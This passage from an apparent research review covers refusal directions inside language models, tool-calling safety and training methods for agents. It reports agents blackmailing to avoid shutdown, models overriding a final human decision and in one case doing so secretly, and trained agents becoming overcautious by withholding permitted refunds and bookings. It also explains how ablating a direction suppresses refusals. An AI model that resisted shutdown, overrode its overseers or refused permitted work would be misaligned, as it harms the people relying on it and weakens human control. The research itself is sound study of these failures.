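The name is slightly imprecise, because this contrast separates harmful from benign requests rather than refused from accepted ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore computed another direction by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it accepted. The two directions largely overlap, with a cosine between 0.69 and 0.86 (1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular).

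Four operations use the direction. In an invented example where each activation has only two numbers, the harmful average is (4, 5) and the benign average is (1, 1). Then *d* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and *r* is (0.6, 0.8). A request with tools has the activation *x* = (2, 3).

| Operation | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Projection: measure the signal | *x*·*r* | 3.6 |
| Ablation: remove the signal | *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r* | (−0.16, 0.12), with projection 0 |
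| Steering: add *c* units of the signal | *x* + *c**r* | (5, 7) for *c* = 5, with projection 8.6 |
| Patching: set the signal to its value *p* in another run | *x* + (*p* − *x*·*r*)*r* | (2.6, 3.8) for *p* = 4.6, with projection 4.6 |

Projection only reads the activation, while the other three operations change it, and the model continues computing from the changed values. Arditi and colleagues introduced this approach to refusal in 2024. They found that ablating a single direction suppressed refusals in chat models, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

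### The signal with tools

Gupta and colleagues compared the projection in matched harmful requests with and without tools. They then patched the projection in each tool run to its value in the chat version of the same request and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

| Model | Signal falls with tools | AUC | Unsafe calls that patching removed | Share replaced by no call | Unsafe share of calls still made |
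|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.81 | 24% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 0.76 | 20% | 13% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | Yes | 0.77 | 34% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 0.79 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.86 | 13% | 9% | 96% |

The refusal signal fell in four of the five models when tools were present, but apparently not by much. In Mistral, the average projections for harmful and benign requests are about 7 units apart, and tools lowered the harmful average by 1.4, about a fifth of the way towards the benign one. In Gemma, the gap is about 18,500 and the drop was about 2,900, or about a sixth of the way.

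The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the signal predicts unsafe calls. It is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1, so 0.76 to 0.86 is a fairly strong association. Llama has the highest AUC even though tools didn't lower its average signal, so its AUC must come from differences between requests. Those differences could exist whether or not tools weaken the signal.

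The signal may also predict whether the model calls a tool at all rather than whether the call is safe. When the models called a tool for a harmful request, 73–100% of the runs were unsafe, so predicting a call is nearly the same as predicting an unsafe one. The patching results support this interpretation. In every model, when patching removed an unsafe call, the model usually made no call and rarely made a safe one. For example, a patched model would usually stop requesting the hospital record rather than request it without the protected information.

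Restoring the signal did not prevent most unsafe calls in four of the five models. Gemma is the exception, but it made unsafe calls on only 13% of the 300 patched prompts, or about 39 cases. Llama is a poor test because its average signal had not fallen, so there was little to restore. It also made unsafe calls on 61% of the prompts before patching, compared with 29% in the behavioural test, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference.

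### Controls that failed

These results can explain refusals only if the direction actually controls refusal, and in several models it failed that test. Ablating it should make a model refuse fewer harmful chat requests. Refusals did fall in Command R (from 68% to 33%), Mistral (49% to 33%) and Llama (71% to 59%). But they rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. (The Gemma figure comes from a corrected version of the direction, because ablating the original one made the model produce broken text.)

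Ablating a random direction changed refusals by at most two percentage points, so the effects aren't just the result of disturbing the model. That conclusion is less certain for Llama because of a second control. Ablating the direction of the model's average activation, which has no particular connection to harm, cut its refusals from 69% to 34%, while ablating the refusal direction cut them only to 62%.

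Steering also worked unevenly across models. When Gupta and colleagues added the full distance between the harmful and benign averages, refusals of benign chat requests rose from 0% to 33% in Qwen and from 1% to 24% in Llama. Mistral and Gemma refused almost none. Command R refused in 41% of its readable outputs, but half of its outputs were broken.

A standard admissibility check asks whether ablation leaves the model's ordinary behaviour intact. It compares the next-token probabilities before ablation, *p*, with those after it, *q*, on harmless prompts:

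KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)), summed over all tokens *t*

The score is 0 if nothing changes, and Arditi and colleagues required it to be below 0.1. Only Command R's direction passed, with 0.04, while Gemma's scored 11.34. Part of the problem is that Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the two averages were furthest apart. Qwen had 4 other candidate layers that passed and Llama had 11, but Mistral and Gemma had none.

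The effect of ablation on tool calls is also hard to reconcile with the direction suppressing harmful calls, because removing it should then produce more of them. Unsafe calls clearly rose only in Command R, from 12% to 18% of harmful requests. They fell from 46% to 24% in Qwen and from 45% to 36% in Llama.

In Llama, strong steering lowered unsafe calls from 52% to 2% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on benign requests from 93% to 12%. Gentler steering in Mistral lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% with no loss of benign tool use. An operator could therefore get a modest improvement from gentle steering, though most of the unsafe calls would remain.

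### A weaker signal or a higher threshold

A model might refuse less often when it has tools, even if it recognizes harm just as well. Suppose it refuses whenever the projection *x*·*r* exceeds a threshold *θ*. It then refuses less often if the projection falls or *θ* rises. Gupta and colleagues found that the projection falls, whereas *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* presents evidence that the threshold rises.

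In its eight models, a direction computed from chat requests still separated harmful from benign requests when tools were present, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. Tools moved the activations along this direction, but no more than along randomly chosen ones. Gupta and colleagues don't report that comparison, so the fall they measured could be part of a general shift unrelated to harm.

At the same projection, models refused less often with tools than in chat. The difference was largest among the third of requests that the models represented as least harmful, where refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

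The size of the threshold difference is uncertain. In five of the eight models, the estimated chat threshold lies below every harmful request in the test, because the models refused nearly all of them. A general shift in the activations could also move the apparent threshold. And the harm directions for chat and tools differ, with cosines from 0.22 to 0.71, so equal projections need not mean that the model treats two requests as equally harmful. (For Llama 3.1 70B the cosine is 0.26, close to the 0.21 that Gupta and colleagues found.)

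The researchers also tested whether the two settings use different neurons, the small units inside each layer. They selected neurons that contributed more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other, then replaced their activity with its average on benign requests. In all seven models with a conventional architecture, this weakened the harm signal more in the setting the neurons were selected for. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, did not consistently show this pattern. The neuron result is good evidence that the models compute the harm signal partly differently when tools are present, but the experiment did not measure refusals or tool calls.

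### What makes a model withhold a call

Nawal and colleagues studied seven models that often wrote a refusal while calling a tool to fetch a web page. To find out which part of a request made the models hold back, the researchers divided each of 147 requests into three parts: a topic, such as a controlled substance; an operation, such as "explain how to produce"; and a phrase asking for detail, such as "step by step". They replaced or removed each part in every combination while keeping the web address the same. The table gives the average calling rate.

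| Rest of the request | Neutral operation | Harmful operation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral topic | 86.3% | 74.0% | 12.3 points |
| Neutral topic, with detail phrase | 83.3% | 70.6% | 12.7 points |
| Harmful topic | 84.8% | 66.3% | 18.5 points |
| Harmful topic, with detail phrase | 81.6% | 48.8% | 32.8 points |

The four differences average 19 points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail phrase. The harmful operation had by far its largest effect when the other two parts were also present, so the models seem to respond to the whole request more than to any one phrase. In a separate test, six of the models called the tool for at least 99.7% of protective or educational requests about the same harmful topics, so the topic alone evidently doesn't stop them.

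The effect varied widely between models. The harmful operation lowered the rate of tool calls by 40.1 points in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 6.1 in Mistral 7B, which rarely called the tool for any of these requests. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, and replacing an operation can also make a request vaguer or less natural, so the 19-point effect can't be attributed to harmfulness alone.

Nawal and colleagues then computed a direction from requests with and without the harmful operation, and ablated it to see whether the models called the tool more often. When they chose the layer and measured the effect on the same requests, the tool-calling rate rose by 12.8 to 50.7 points in five models. On held-out requests, the rate rose in only four, by 2.0 to 9.5 points more than with a random direction. For Granite 3.1 8B, the estimate fell from about 51 points to 8. Gupta and colleagues' results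 might shrink in a similar test.

Nawal and colleagues ran the most direct test of the link between refusing and calling the tool. They computed a text-refusal direction from safety refusals and compliant answers without the tool, steered the models along it, and subtracted the effect of steering equally strongly in a random direction.

| Model | Change in calls on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −71.4 points |
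| Hermes 3 8B | −33.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.9 points |
| Granite 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B | No usable comparison |

For Granite and Llama 3.2, the random push had already changed the calling rate so much that no further effect could show, and Mistral 7B made too few calls at the start to show one. The researchers also chose the strength separately for each model after exploratory runs, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable across models. Still, a random push can't explain effects of 33 and 71 points. In some models, the signal for refusing in words clearly affects whether the model calls the tool. In Qwen2.5 the link has the opposite sign, much as ablation had the opposite of its expected effect on refusals in Qwen3-14B.

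The two studies therefore support a partial link, varying by model, between refusing and calling tools. They don't support the idea that one refusal signal governs both and that the presence of tools simply weakens it. They also don't show that text and tool calls depend on separate decisions, which Cartagena and Teixeira suggested for GPT-5.2, since the same intervention can affect both.

These models have at most 70 billion parameters, and the experiments don't include extended reasoning. The lack of reasoning may matter for current agents, because *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that simple steering of refusal works less well when a model writes out its reasoning first.

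The internal signals may also add little to what an observer could learn from the request. Nawal and colleagues trained a classifier on activations to distinguish harmful requests that led to a call from their neutral versions. It reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that used only the wording of the request reached 0.97 to 0.98. The activation classifier also flagged 91% to 100% of harmless requests about the same topics, so it had mostly learned to recognize the topic. Gupta and colleagues don't compare their signal with a text-only classifier.

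### The decision to call, the tool and the arguments

Several studies look inside models for the decision to use a tool in ordinary, harmless work. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept only pairs where the verb had this effect, then averaged the difference in activations between the two requests to get a "tool-call vector". In Qwen3-8B, adding this vector to the activations for "discuss" requests always produced a call, and subtracting it from those for "write" requests always prevented one.

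In long telecom support conversations from τ²-Bench, subtracting the same vector stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of these decisions. Seven models showed the same general pattern, though in Granite the vector worked less well on new kinds of request.

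Gong and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to find out what makes the model tend to call tools. The table shows the average probability that Qwen3-8B begins its response with a tool call.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Request for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool schemas and call format | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and call format | 95% | 41% |
| Call format only | 100% | 99.5% |
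| Role and tool schemas | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The instructions on how to format a call alone made the model call a tool almost every time. With the full prompt, a verb such as "discuss" suppressed that tendency. Most of the difference inside the model came from features that were more active on requests for analysis and made a call less likely. When the researchers switched off the five strongest of these features, the model made calls on 25.5% of the analysis requests, up from none.

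Natural-language instructions can therefore prevent a tool call through an identifiable process inside the model. But following a user's request to discuss code is easier than following an operator's rule that blocks a refund the customer is demanding, because the user who wants to discuss code doesn't want the model to run anything. Gong and colleagues didn't test such operator rules, nor did they test how the model chooses between tools or sets argument values.

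Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool a model chooses. For each tool, they averaged the model's activations over two or three requests that needed it, then steered the model by adding the difference between two tools' averages. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of pairs from a list of 15 tools. At the last layer, the steering did little more than raise the probability of the new tool's name. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, it worked better than raising that probability directly, so part of the choice exists before the model selects the name.

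Wu and colleagues could not control the value of an argument in this way. After a switch, some models filled in arguments that suited the new tool, but they did much the same when the researchers just gave them its name. In the shop example, this would mean being able to change `issue_refund` to `request_approval` but not 180 to 90. The model may still have an internal signal for the amount, but it may take more than one direction to represent a number that the model must work out from the order.

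### Rules in the system prompt

The closest internal evidence on operators' rules comes from text replies, not tool calls. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conflicting formatting rules, such as a system prompt that required JSON and a user who asked for plain prose. Every model followed at least 94% of the rules when there was no conflict. When the rules conflicted, the rate at which models followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

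A classifier could predict from Llama's activations, just before it began to answer, which side of the conflict the model would follow, with 97% accuracy when both outcomes were equally common. Predictions based only on the rules and the style of the two messages were 80% accurate. The activations therefore contained information about the outcome beyond what the type of conflict revealed.

Steering along the average of four directions, one for each conflict tested, raised the share of usable replies that followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%. So a direction that accurately predicts a decision can't necessarily change it. This may also explain why Gupta and colleagues' signal predicted unsafe calls much better than it prevented them.

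Two other studies suggest why a model might break a rule that it has processed. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found that models internally detect conflicts between the system prompt and the user but don't resolve them consistently. In one example from *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model that followed the user's instruction concentrated its attention on the user's text rather than the system prompt.

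*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested whether making a constraint explicit inside the model would help, by patching activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into one where the model had overlooked it. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the odds of the right answer over the tempting wrong one by a factor of about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect, although a classifier could detect the constraint in the activations 88% of the time. A clearer statement of the rule might be enough for Qwen, but GPT-OSS seems to need help using information it already has.

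*The Agent Knew* (2026) comes closer to tool use. It pairs tasks in which an agent lacks permission for a critical action with matched tasks in which the action is authorized, and measures the activations just before the agent acts. It reports that these activations can be used to predict unauthorized actions and help stop them. The matched tasks first differ in something the agent observes while working, so the comparison tests a fact about permission rather than the presence of a written rule.

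No published study appears to trace a rule from the system prompt to the choice of tool or the value of an argument. Gong and colleagues' method could be adapted to do this. An experimenter could give the model the same request for a $180 refund under two system prompts, one requiring approval for refunds above $100 and the other for refunds above $200. Only one number in the prompt differs, but the correct call changes from `request_approval` to `issue_refund`. If patching activations from one run into the other switched the call, the experimenter could locate where the rule takes effect, then repeat the test with text replies to see whether the location is the same.

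## Training that changes tool behaviour

Further training changes the model itself, whereas steering and patching change it only while an experiment runs. Several groups have used further training to change how agents use tools. Some of this work trains values or refusals, and some trains models to follow rules given in the prompt, which is what the shop needs for its $100 refund limit.

### Safety training that left out tools

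*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account from a developer. It concerns a problem Anthropic had reported a year earlier. In fictional test scenarios, agents from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes did serious harm. In one scenario, an agent with access to company email learns that it will be shut down and can try to prevent this by threatening to reveal an employee's affair.

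Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such conduct.
- Training in other skills had spread badly into ethical behaviour.
- Safety training had left a gap, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on expectations from its original training text, which includes many stories about AIs that behave badly.

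Anthropic now thinks the gap in its safety training is largely responsible. When it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its safety data was ordinary chats without tool use. This had worked for models that people used mostly for chat, but it did not work for agents.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, so when it plays another AI, it may rely more on expectations it formed before that training. It still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehaviour.

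Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a small Claude model a further round of safety training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The behaviour of all four improved, including a version with no special preparation. This suggests that the safety training had not been rewarding misconduct, since more of it should then have made the models worse.

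That is reasonable evidence against an accidental reward, but it hardly tests whether training in other skills caused the damage, because the round used only tasks that target harmlessness and left out coding and other skills training. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that better safety data improved conduct. That doesn't establish the cause either, because good safety training could suppress a bad tendency wherever it came from.

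### Right actions and good reasons

Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misconduct only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of situations in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 runs in which the agent did not take the unethical option. Average misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell from 22% to 15%.

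They then generated new responses with instructions added to the system prompt, such as to work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas the earlier ones often just ignored the temptation. With the best set of instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

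The most efficient dataset consisted of advice chats and contained no agent scenarios. In each chat, the user asked for advice about a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to relax a rule that requires human approval before automatic defences affect more than 10% of the network. The assistant declines to recommend a number. It suggests finding out why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout, and looks for ways to make approval faster.

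| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Form | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right actions, 30 million tokens | Agent scenarios | 15% |
| Right actions with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | Agent scenarios | About 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | Agent scenarios | About 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewrite | Chat | 19% |
| Ethical advice, final version, 3 million tokens | Chat | About 1% |

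(The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the last figure as zero, but its results section credits the final rewrite with a 19-fold reduction from 19%, which implies about 1%.)

Training on 3 million tokens of chat nearly solved the problem without matching the form of the tests. This seems to undercut the diagnosis that Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted of chats. The table also shows that matching the form of the tests was not enough, since 30 million tokens in that form barely helped when the examples contained the right actions without much reasoning.

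A gap in the content of the training would fit the results better than a gap in its form. In most of Anthropic's basic safety tasks for reinforcement learning, a user makes a harmful request, and the system prompt is short or absent. These tasks give a model practice in refusing, but little practice in weighing a good goal against a rule that blocks it. In the advice chats, a user faces that conflict. Kutasov and colleagues emphasize that this makes the chats very different from the tests, where the model faces it. The chats do differ in form, but their subject is close to that of the tests.

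The subject of the training data is not enough by itself either. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, chats on the same dilemmas left misconduct at 19%. The unrevised answers already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so it is unclear what the rewrite added. A cleaner test would compare equal amounts of chats and tasks with tools that contain the same dilemmas and reasoning.

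Training on near copies of a test also makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best on a broader automated audit.

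### Stories, documents and unused tools

If the model falls back on what it has read about AIs, training it on different text about AIs should change how it acts. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model (one that has learned only to continue text) on these, then on a modest amount of generic chat. Using a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% is much higher than the 22% above because it covers only the blackmail tests and comes from newly trained models, not the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

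None of the stories targeted blackmail or resembled the tests. Many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation well. The benefit grew with the amount of text, up to the 350 million tokens tested, and persisted through later reinforcement learning. This result is the best support for the idea that models fall back on earlier expectations, because the texts changed what an agent did without demonstrating the task.

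Only one experiment added tools to the safety training, so it is the closest test of the chat-only explanation. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to their simple chat tasks without changing the users' messages. The tools were never useful for the request. With these tools added, models improved faster on the misconduct tests. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect as substantial in the introduction but as "small but significant" in the results section.

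Even a small effect may not be due entirely to the tools. The same change made the system prompts longer and more varied, and some described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. Training on misleading system prompts could help an agent whether or not the prompt lists any tools. Adding only the tool definitions would have isolated their effect.

### When values conflict with instructions

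All of this trains values rather than obedience to the prompt, and the two can conflict. In one of the blackmail transcripts, the model justifies the threat by its "primary goal of serving American interests", which the scenario had assigned. The model gave that goal too much weight, so the training had to teach it that a goal in the prompt doesn't justify every means.

In one training variant, Kutasov and colleagues used a system prompt that instructed the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and trained it on responses in which it behaved well anyway. This reduced misconduct more than training without that prompt. It is a sensible way to prevent blackmail, but it trains the model to disregard its operator's written instructions. Nobody has reported whether it also makes a model less reliable at following ordinary rules, such as a refund limit.

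*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when their values and instructions conflict. In its fictional scenario, an agent at an AI company is working on an experiment that it has objected to on ethical grounds, and the project lead has told it that the decision is final. The researchers ran each model through the scenario 20 times and counted the runs in which it blocked or altered the experiment anyway.

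| Model | Intervened and told the team | Intervened secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, including the four in the table. Those four models were honest about their interventions but still overrode a decision that was not theirs to make. The methods may not have caused this, since models from other companies intervened about as often. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would provoke such behaviour, working mainly with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. Even so, an operator can't infer from a low blackmail rate that a model will accept a final decision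 it disagrees with.

### Refusals taught in plain text

Nawal and colleagues directly tested whether chat training carries over to tool calls. They fine-tuned their seven open-weight models on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tools. They then measured how often each model fetched a web page for 296 other harmful requests, and for harmless requests to summarize the same pages.

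| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before → after | Calls on harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% → 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% → 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100% |

Before the training, all seven models called the tool for at least 95% of the harmless requests. In the first three rows, calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6 to 61.5 percentage points with little loss of legitimate use. Of the other four models, Llama 3.2 called the tool less often for harmless requests as well, and Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using it altogether. Qwen2.5 kept calling it, but its output degenerated into repeated tool-call tokens.

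So training on text alone can change tool calls, sometimes by a lot, but it can also fail badly. Nawal and colleagues trained each of the seven models once, with the same settings, so a different recipe might have worked for some of the models that failed.

Refusal training affected the four models in the same order as the earlier steering experiment. In that experiment, strengthening the signal for written refusals reduced harmful calls most in Mistral Nemo, then in Hermes, then in Llama 3.1, and increased them in Qwen2.5. With only four models, the match could be a coincidence, and Qwen2.5's result is hard to interpret because its output was broken. But the match suggests that a steering test, which takes little compute, might predict whether training a model on text will also change its actions.

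We can also roughly compare the refusal training with written instructions in two of the models. In Hermes, the written warnings that Nawal and colleagues tried cut harmful calls by 35.8 points, while the refusal training cut them by 54.8, a clear advantage. In Llama 3.1, the reductions were 16.2 and 19.6 points, so training had almost no advantage.

This pilot trains a habit of refusing, not obedience to an operator. Its only test for needless refusals uses requests for summaries, which are easy to distinguish from the harmful requests. A model that has become too cautious might still summarize every page but decline a chemistry teacher's question about a dangerous reaction.

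### Training on a procedure

Shin fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on examples of good procedure instead of refusals. The examples were runs in which a model had correctly opened files one at a time after a correction. The share of correct tool choices rose to 67%, but the models still completed none of the tasks by the required method.

Shin suggests that the original training, which bases rewards on text rather than on observed actions, still limits the models. A simpler explanation may be that opening 50 files in a row is too long a task for models of this size, however well they choose their tools. The pilot had only 24 sessions, and Shin calls it preliminary.

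The experiment doesn't show that the models learned to follow a written instruction. All the training examples demonstrate the same method, so a model could have learned to use the tool that reads single files regardless of the instruction. Telling the trained model to use the batch tool would test this. A model that had learned to follow instructions would switch tools instead of continuing to open files individually.

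### Critiques of each action

Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained small models with a company policy in the system prompt, which is much closer to the shop's situation. Their method uses feedback on every action, because a failed conversation doesn't reveal which step went wrong. It has three stages:

1. Qwen3-32B attempts 500 retail tasks, five times each.
2. Other models judge every action and write an explanation. An action is valid only if it contains no invented information, breaks no policy rule and uses the right tool.
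3. A small model learns from these judgements to act as a critic. The critic then checks new attempts at the same tasks, and a separate small model learns from the successful ones to act as the agent.

The second-stage judges are given the correct solution, which makes their labels more reliable, but the trained critic gets only the information the agent had at the time. The agent can work alone or with the critic checking each step. The table shows single-attempt success on simulated jobs, most of which come from τ-bench and a related benchmark. All the training was in the retail domain.

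| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.2% | 32.5% | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 27.6% | 13.5% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| Trained with CAST | 26.1% | 19.0% | 26.4% | 33.8% |
| Trained with CAST, plus critic | 28.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 14.1% | 13.5% | 31.9% | 32.5% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 27.6% | 14.0% | 29.2% | 37.5% |
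| Trained with CAST | 30.0% | 9.5% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| Trained with CAST, plus critic | 29.8% | 20.5% | 38.9% | 32.5% |

Ordinary training on successful runs produced most of the sharp rise in retail scores. CAST's critiques mainly improved consistency. The 4B agent succeeded in all four attempts on 16.5% of retail tasks with CAST and 12.2% with ordinary training.

Both CAST agents did worse under the airline's policy than the untrained models when they worked alone. An agent that had learned to follow whatever policy is in its prompt should also have improved there, so the CAST agents may have learned the retail rules, or retail habits, instead of the general skill.

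The fall may exaggerate the damage, however, because an agent can pass many of the airline tasks by doing little. The untrained 4B model scored 32.5% on airline tasks but 7.2% on retail tasks, which would make sense if it was mostly inactive. An agent that learns to act more would then lose points on the airline tasks even if it understood policy as well as before. Saeidi and colleagues report task success, not the share of calls that break a rule, so their results can't show whether its understanding got worse. The telecom and telehealth scores don't help much, since those tests have only 18 and 20 tasks.

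The critics' errors matter when a language model's verdicts are used as a reward. GPT-4.1, used as a critic without special training, objected to about 66% of correct actions, while the two trained critics objected to 18% and 15%. Qwen3-32B's average success rate fell from 31.7% to 22.8% when GPT-4.1 was its critic. In this setup the mistaken objections only caused needless revisions, but in training they would teach the agent to avoid correct calls.

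### Rewarding the calls themselves

A program that checks the calls avoids that kind of misjudgement, and a reward based on its checks depends on the agent's actions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) uses a reward that discourages an agent from calling a risky tool before it has properly tried the standard ones. The shop could use a similar reward to train its agent to offer store credit before a bank refund.

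Elkoussy and Perez come closest to training obedience. They reported that their model complied better with procedures it had not seen in training. They built 300 training tasks from 15 patterns, gave the tools neutral names such as `tool_a`, swapped the tools between tasks, and sometimes added an extra call at the start or end. Memorizing one sequence would not have earned a high reward, so the model had to work out the right steps for each task. But the tools do integer arithmetic and nobody presses the agent to skip a step, so the results don't show whether such training would help an agent resist a customer who demands a refund.

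Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained Qwen3-8B to avoid forbidden calls under that kind of pressure, using tasks from AgentDojo, which contain planted instructions. The model attempted the training tasks several times, and the policy-checking code from Yu's work with Kim and Choi sorted the attempts. Training then made the model favour successful attempts without a violation over attempts with one. Yu cut off the attempts with a violation right after the forbidden call to concentrate the training on that call.

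Yu also trained models with other choices of bad runs to find out whether the policy information mattered. Yu tested the models on new tasks, with no software blocking any calls.

| Bad runs used in training | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Runs that broke the policy | 10.3% | 39.9% |
| Any failed runs, about half with a violation | 20.2% | 45.1% |
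| Runs in which an attack succeeded | 22.0% | 40.2% |
| Failed runs without a violation | 31.9% | 41.0% |

The trained model committed fewer violations as the share of bad runs containing a violation rose, so general practice at the tasks can't explain most of the improvement. When Yu trained on banking and travel tasks and tested on office tasks, violations still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, mostly on tools that the office tasks share with the travel tasks. But violations involving file deletion, which only the office tasks include, rose from 3.9% to 8.3% of runs.

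The agent seems to have learned, roughly, not to act on people or things the user hasn't named. That is useful, but it differs from reading and applying a policy. The verdicts come from fixed rules in the code for each group of tasks, so the training doesn't require the agent to consult a written rule. If the shop trained its agent this way and later raised the limit to $200, the agent might keep withholding refunds of $150.

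### The cost in withheld calls

Rewards for following rules can make an agent too cautious. Yu describes the reward for a run as

*r* = *u* − *λv*,

where *u* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if not, *v* is the number of forbidden calls, and *λ* is the penalty for each. Yu used the two parts to sort runs and didn't maximize *r* directly, but the formula shows where the caution comes from.

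Suppose the shop's agent thinks there is a probability *q* that a refund is allowed. If it pays, it earns 1 when the refund is allowed and −*λ* when it isn't (assuming that a forbidden refund doesn't complete the task). If it does nothing, it earns 0. Paying is the better choice only if

*q* − *λ*(1 − *q*) > 0, which means *q* > *λ* / (1 + *λ*).

The agent should pay when it is more than 50% sure that a refund is allowed if the penalty is 1, and more than 80% sure if the penalty is 4. An agent that can't tell allowed refunds from forbidden ones may do best by refusing them all.

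Something like this happened in Yu's experiment, though the overall completion rate does not show it because gains on office tasks offset losses elsewhere. After training, completion of travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, and completion of the tasks that required the agent to change something fell from 64.3% to zero. Allowed calls to the banking tool that sends money fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs.

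The checking code caused part of the problem. In banking, it wrongly rejected a payment that the user had requested, so the training data contained no approved example of sending money. But the agent also stopped adding events to the travel calendar, even though the data contained 25 legitimate uses of it. Yu limited the number of bad examples for each tool, which helped with the office tasks but not with travel.

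After training, the agent still used some guarded tools. In 41 pairs of nearly identical situations, it never made the forbidden call, down from 56.1% of the time before training. It made the permitted call slightly more often, 24.4% of the time, up from 19.5%. All of those permitted calls were payments or emails, so the agent had learned to tell permitted calls from forbidden ones for some tools. For hotel bookings and calendar events, it made neither call.

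The most extreme case came from τ²-Bench's airline tasks, where Yu applied the same kind of training to a model already trained on them. The resulting agent made no changes to any booking in 60 conversations, so it broke no rules about changes. It still passed 31.7% of the tasks, more than the original model's 21.7% before any training. A developer who looked only at violations and task success would have counted this as an improvement, even though the agent could no longer change a customer's flight.
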